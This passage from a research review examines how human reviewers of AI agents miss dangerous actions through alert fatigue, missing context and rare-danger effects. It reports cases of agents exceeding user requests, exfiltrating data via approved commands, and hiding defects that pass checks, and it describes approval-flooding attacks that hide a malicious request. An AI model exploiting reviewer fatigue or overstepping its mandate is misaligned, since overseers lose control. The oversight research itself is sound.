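The main difference is probably what people expected. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write code, and each saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The commands and the people also differed, so the gap between the two catch rates does not measure the effect of expectation alone.

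Players' vigilance also led to false alarms. They blocked one harmless command, which clears old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Wauters also found that players missed more threats towards the end of a session, although they may have been rushing as time ran out.

The threat that players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. The command runs a script stored in the project, which in the game sent data to an outside server. The script was included in the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, but a player who read only the prompt could not have known that the command was dangerous.

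### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong action when information is missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

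Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
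| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers stopped more unsafe requests when they had more information. The further improvement from arranging the log's facts better may be due to chance, because its margin of error includes zero. A session lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had little time to tire and good reason to look closely. Those given the short description still approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

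Better information takes longer to read. Fifty requests would take about 28 minutes at the speed of the last group, compared with 14 minutes for the short descriptions. A developer who finds the short version exhausting may switch the longer one off. Concrete evidence may still be worth the effort. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, although they may just be more careful people.

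*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information, with some reports in both groups. People report incidents when something has gone wrong, so these figures do not show how often users stopped a harmful action.

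### Whether fewer prompts help

If people miss dangerous requests because they see too many prompts, they should do better with fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three designs on 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

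The first group had to approve or block every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and let through 94.1% of the others, taking about eight seconds per decision. In the second group, software let through eight of the requested actions and asked people about the remaining ten actions, seven of which were unrequested. This cut the number of prompts by almost half and raised the share that were unrequested from 39% to 70%. Yet people in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the first group.

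A third group wrote their own rules before the day began, such as whether the assistant could spend money always, only after asking, or never. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and did worse than the first group. When the assistant asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Setting the rules may have reassured them that the assistant was under control.

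These results show that a design can interrupt people less without making them better at refusing. They do not disprove alert fatigue, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. In the warning experiments, people also still answered quickly when 39% of warnings were true, so there may have been little room for improvement when the share rose to 70%.

Some of the approvals in Yan's study were also reasonable. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as unrequested. People were clearly reading the prompts, and many probably wanted the phone call.

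### The same reviewers over time

People can also miss an agent's mistakes when it asks for their attention only a few times. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 defects (39%). After most of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

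The programmers' attention seemed to recover briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people relaxing as soon as the agent gets something right. The programmers also did better in the second half of the study (51% compared with 28%), after seeing their results from the first, so feedback, practice or both may have helped. Fixing a subtle defect also takes more skill than refusing a command.

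The best evidence on whether the same people change over months comes from reviews of finished code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share software, an agent can propose a change that a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews in 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, which avoids the problem in Anthropic's experiment of comparing different people.

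Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers did not become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think submissions spent longer in a queue, which would mean that reviewers' workload grew along with their experience. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant known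 defects in the submissions and check whether each reviewer caught fewer of them over time.

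## How far does this evidence carry over to escalated decisions?

Besides asking people to approve commands and review code, AI systems might ask them whether a care robot should overrule a patient or whether to shut down a plant that the system monitors. Some researchers expect people to respond to such requests as they respond to alerts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can check, and people scrutinize repeated approval requests less and less until their review becomes reflexive.

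The argument from alerts to escalations has five premises:

1. People dismiss most requests when the requests are frequent and mostly needless.
2. Some of the requests they dismiss are dangerous, and they would have caught these with more attention.
3. People treat escalated decisions in the same way as alerts.
4. The more cases a system escalates, the smaller the share of dangerous ones that people catch.
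5. Past some point, this loss outweighs the extra dangerous cases that the system shows them.

If all five hold, a system that escalates too often loses human review.

### Testing the premises

People clearly dismiss most requests when most are needless (premise 1). Doctors override 80% to 90% of drug interaction alerts, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. A careful reader would have done the same with most of these requests.

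Premise 2, that inattention makes people dismiss dangerous requests, is harder to show. Van der Sijs attributed only 8 of 63 errors by junior doctors to acting without conscious attention. The planted-command experiment is stronger evidence because its testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, but the test environment gave them little reason to care.

Whether people treat escalations like alerts (premise 3) depends on the escalation. Claude Code users approve nearly all commands but reject 39% of plans, so they don't treat every request from an agent as a formality.

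The evidence that the catch rate falls as requests increase (premise 4) is weak. The declines in the New York clinics and in Anthropic's experiment both have other possible explanations, and the people in Yan's study who saw fewer prompts were no better at refusing. No study has tested the premise directly by giving the same reviewers planted cases at several request volumes.

The claim that the loss eventually outweighs the gain (premise 5) rests mainly on a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most hard to judge, and had software score the risk of each. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer made no mistakes until it reached a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%.

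| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds or three quarters of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that a study of real people would have to measure how fast they tire. The actions were also unusually difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work.

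The loss in such a model comes from mixing safe cases with dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous cases among the first 50 of the day and 5% after that. A narrow rule escalates 50 cases, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 1.7 on average. A broad rule escalates 100 cases, with 12 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The reviewer catches 17% of the first six and 5% of the other six, or about 1.3 on average. To do better, the broad rule would need at least 16 dangerous cases among the 100 it escalates.

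But if the reviewer saw the broad rule's riskiest cases first, so that ten of the 12 dangerous ones were among the first 50, the reviewer would catch 1.8 of them. Escalating more cases would then do no harm that day. A reviewer could work in this order when decisions can wait until evening, but a developer whose agent stops at every prompt has to answer each one as it arrives.

### Differences between alerts and escalations

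A drug alert appears after the doctor has already made a choice, and her order is the default. Escalation has an advantage here because it may have no default. If a robot asks whether to respect a patient's refusal or call the nurse, the reviewer can't answer by clicking "continue" and has to give the question at least some thought.

Many systems lose this advantage because they propose an answer for the person to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's platform for building agents. With "user confirmation", the person approves the action that the agent proposes. With "return of control", the person can change the action's details or add information before the agent continues. The evidence from alerts should carry over better to user confirmation than to return of control.

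On the other hand, the doctor has usually seen the patient, while the reviewer of an escalation may know nothing about the case. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer must track an agent's goal, plan, and past and present actions, and that current interfaces do not support this. They report that experienced developers cope by assuming the agent will follow its plan. A reviewer could therefore give a worse answer to an escalation than a doctor gives to an alert, even after thinking about it more.

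Dismissing an escalated decision also has different consequences from dismissing an alert. A doctor can dismiss an alert in a second and continue working. An agent that has escalated a decision waits for an answer, so anyone who ignores the request will notice that the work has stopped. But the quickest way to restart the work is usually to approve, so impatient people are inclined to approve, just as impatient doctors are inclined to override alerts.

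Designers can weaken the pressure to approve by making sure that a refusal causes little delay. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, when the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the agent responded the same way to a person's refusal, approving would save the person little time.

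Sometimes waiting is dangerous. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests AI models on dilemmas in which both acting and waiting for a human could do harm. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a developing leak. Each minute its request spends in a queue could make the leak worse, so a heavy load of escalations would do damage even if the reviewer judged every case perfectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than a mistake. It adds that people under pressure will routinely use an exception if using it leaves no record.

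Alerts nearly always interrupt someone who is doing something else, whereas an organisation can send escalations to a person whose only job is to review them. That person has time to check requests that a busy doctor would sensibly ignore. This makes a higher rate of escalation possible, just as the pipeline operators could handle a higher rate of alarms because they had nothing else to do.

Even dedicated reviewers have limits, as airport security officers show when they miss weapons despite doing little but look for them. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research on alarm fatigue in hospitals and computer security, and proposes sending reviews to people according to how much capacity they have left. It criticises the "false comfort of routing that assumes a tireless reviewer". Remaining capacity is difficult to measure, however, when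 the measure has to reflect judgement as well as activity.

Drug alerts involve no adversary, but an attacker who can influence an agent might flood its reviewer with harmless requests and hide a malicious one among them. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who tires after 25 cases. Under a rule that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. Under a rule that escalated 26%, it never succeeded with fewer than about 100. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Hospital data may therefore understate the danger of escalating too often in systems that outsiders can reach.

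### Decisions with no agreed answer

Pharmacists and doctors who review drug overrides usually agree about which were wrong. Moral dilemmas are harder to agree on, because ethical theories can conflict even when everyone knows all the facts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that sees someone drowning, but another person on the bridge is blocking its way. To reach the first person in time, the robot may have to push the second into the water. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) accepts that people, too, lack consensus on moral questions.

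Reviewers can disagree even about practical questions of risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 in the drug studies. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

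Disagreement about the right answer makes inattention harder to detect, though it does not make reviewers less attentive. If a reviewer never reads the details and always tells the robot to attempt the rescue, nobody can prove that any one answer was wrong. A hospital, by contrast, can discover that its doctors missed 15 of 28 relevant alerts.

Researchers could still measure attention by adding a fact that settles the dilemma. In the scenarios from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, extra context can make everyone affected prefer the same option and give the agent explicit permission to take it. In the bridge example, the person in the way might be a strong swimmer who shouts to the robot to push past. Reviewers who read the request should then give the obvious answer, whatever ethical theory they hold. If half of them answer differently, that half probably isn't reading the request.

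Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 16 of the programmers fixed one hidden defect and missed another. They rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. A reviewer's report of checking less carefully than usual may therefore be a useful warning, though people whose jobs depend on the answer might be less honest.

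Dilemmas could also produce many escalations. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The models could decide or escalate, and they escalated 68% to 100% of cases. The paper describes this as appropriate because such questions have no objectively correct answer. But a system that followed this as a rule would send people nearly every dilemma, however many arose.

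### Whether human review is worth protecting

Limiting escalations makes sense only if people improve decisions when they are rested and have enough time. The philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that they often do not. People who receive advice from an AI system mistake difficult cases for easy ones, he says, so they follow the advice least when it would help them most. He thinks decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the system. On this view, reducing escalations would not solve the problem, because reviewers judge poorly even when rested.

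The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* makes a similar case about military targeting. If the cues that guide a soldier are systematic enough to be useful, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier instead relies on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, the power to override the machine is a poor safeguard. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Ben Green's criticism that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms lack empirical support.

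Anthropic's experiment supports the critics for decisions about commands that nothing has flagged. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding them as a second safeguard would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. But the testers didn't know these commands were unusual, and a person who receives only flagged requests would have more reason to look closely. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

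These arguments for deferring to machines work best where someone can establish which decision was right, which is easy for a command that deletes a database. Nobody can show that the machine's answer is more accurate in the case of the robot on the bridge, and people may want a human to decide because someone should be responsible for the choice.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from many of the same weaknesses. They think developers should design agents around what overseers need, with pauses at important points and displays that help people regain their understanding of the work. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue. Both sides have limited evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

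### An escalation budget

If a designer does want a person to decide, a simple calculation shows how many cases that person can review:

Cases per day = usable review time / time per case

Suppose a reviewer works on escalations for six hours a day but can use only half of that time for careful review, because the rest goes on breaks, notes and follow-up. At five minutes per case, the reviewer can handle 180 / 5 = 36 cases a day. The number of dangerous cases caught is then:

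Expected catches = cases × share needing intervention × catch rate

The table assumes that 10% of cases need intervention and uses the early and late catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. All the numbers are illustrative, not recommended limits.

| Minutes per case | Cases per day | Cases needing intervention | Caught at 17% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 18 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
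| 5 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, a system has to show the reviewer 3.4 times as many dangerous cases for the same number to be caught (0.17 / 0.05). If the share of cases needing intervention stays the same, the reviewer's load would rise from 36 cases a day to about 122, which would take more than ten hours at five minutes each. Fitting them into the three usable hours would leave less than 90 seconds per case, which might lower the catch rate further.

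The table seems to favour quick reviews only because it uses the same catch rate at every speed. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Even so, five minutes might be too short to find such a defect, and at 10.8 minutes per case the reviewer could handle only 16 cases a day. Working twice as fast catches more dangerous cases only if the catch rate falls by less than half and there are enough further dangerous cases to review. If the system has only 36 cases that day, finishing them early doesn't increase the number caught.

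The budget doesn't give a single safe escalation rate, because every number in it depends on the type of work. A reviewer might need 20 seconds to judge a shell command and an hour to judge a decision about a patient's treatment. The safe rate also depends on how serious a miss would be. At a 17% catch rate, reviewers would miss 83 of every 100 dangerous cases, which might be tolerable for spelling changes on a website but not for drug doses.

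The escalation rate also depends on how well a system predicts its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, probably because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes. With 1,000 tasks a day and 36 reviews per person, the first would need 11 reviewers and the second nine.

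*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise treats escalation as a use of limited human attention. If people have to review every action equally, each one gets less scrutiny as the number of actions grows. It cites an experiment in which escalating selected cases improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1%. That supports choosing carefully which cases to escalate, but the best number would still differ from one system to another.

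Some proposals would manage the escalation rate while a system is running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a legal design in which the agent's mandate fixes how often it may escalate. If the agent exceeds that rate, the design either narrows what it may do or requires a second person's approval. The design also records the name of the person who gave each approval, so others can trace a careless one. The paper notes that the design cannot ensure that the person thinks about the request.

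### When dangerous cases are rare

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may miss dangerous cases if nearly all the others are safe. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did.

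This means needless escalations can do harm in a second way. Suppose a system escalates 20 cases, ten of them dangerous. At the miss rate in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer would catch about nine of the ten. If the system also escalates 980 safe cases, the dangerous ones make up 1% of the total, and the reviewer would catch seven. Even without getting tired, the reviewer would miss two more dangerous cases because such cases had become rarer.

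The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an American hospital's normal screening over nine months. Fourteen radiologists read them alongside real patients' images, about 1% of which showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, so half the images showed cancer.

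The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session. In the later session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers their group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone who expected them. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the later session was a study and that no patient's care depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

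*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that publication bias may have inflated the average.

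If reviewers miss rare dangers mainly because they demand more evidence before flagging one, they might catch more if their employer told them that a false alarm does little harm. But they may also miss dangers because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that drifting attention caused most of the misses of rare targets. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter sessions might help more than new instructions.

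A safer agent can still reduce the number of dangerous cases that get past the reviewer, even though the low-prevalence effect means the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If 100 of 1,000 escalated cases are dangerous and the reviewer misses 16%, 16 get through. If the agent improves until only ten of the 1,000 are dangerous and the reviewer misses 30%, three get through.

A system that rarely escalates also gives reviewers too little practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when finally needed. This problem concerns the number of cases people handle, whereas the search experiments concern the share that are dangerous. A reviewer who sees two cases a month, both dangerous,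 might be alert but out of practice.

Planting extra dangerous cases is an obvious remedy for their rarity. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a version of this in an online study where 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells in images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. These were mixed with practice images, and people learned the right answer after each practice image. When half of the practice images, rather than 20%, showed a cancerous cell, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

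Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, expected planted targets to work better than a second reader. They raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% and halved the number of real images each person read, to keep the workload the same. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without was about the same. They did not recommend a clinical trial. But for an AI agent, a false alarm may cause only a short delay, so a shift towards caution could still be worthwhile.

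Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which, when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Majority votes can even increase misses. Epping and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images showed one. Majority voting among seven students produced more misses than the average student made.

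The same arithmetic applies to escalations. If three reviewers each catch 17% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, a majority vote will catch only about 8%. Letting any one of them block a request will catch about 43%, but it will also block more safe requests. In practice, the gain from letting any one reviewer block would probably be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same requests.

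Rarity can also make people stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked volunteers to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some volunteers. Those volunteers began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, while the others did not.

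Feedback may explain why people became stricter here but missed more targets in the search experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect is stronger when people learn after each answer whether they were right, because the feedback keeps reminding them that targets are rare. Without feedback, people in several experiments began to count more things as targets. A reviewer of moral dilemmas seldom learns whether a decision was right, so they might refuse more and more harmless requests. A developer who approves commands gets a kind of feedback whenever nothing breaks, and might become more lenient.
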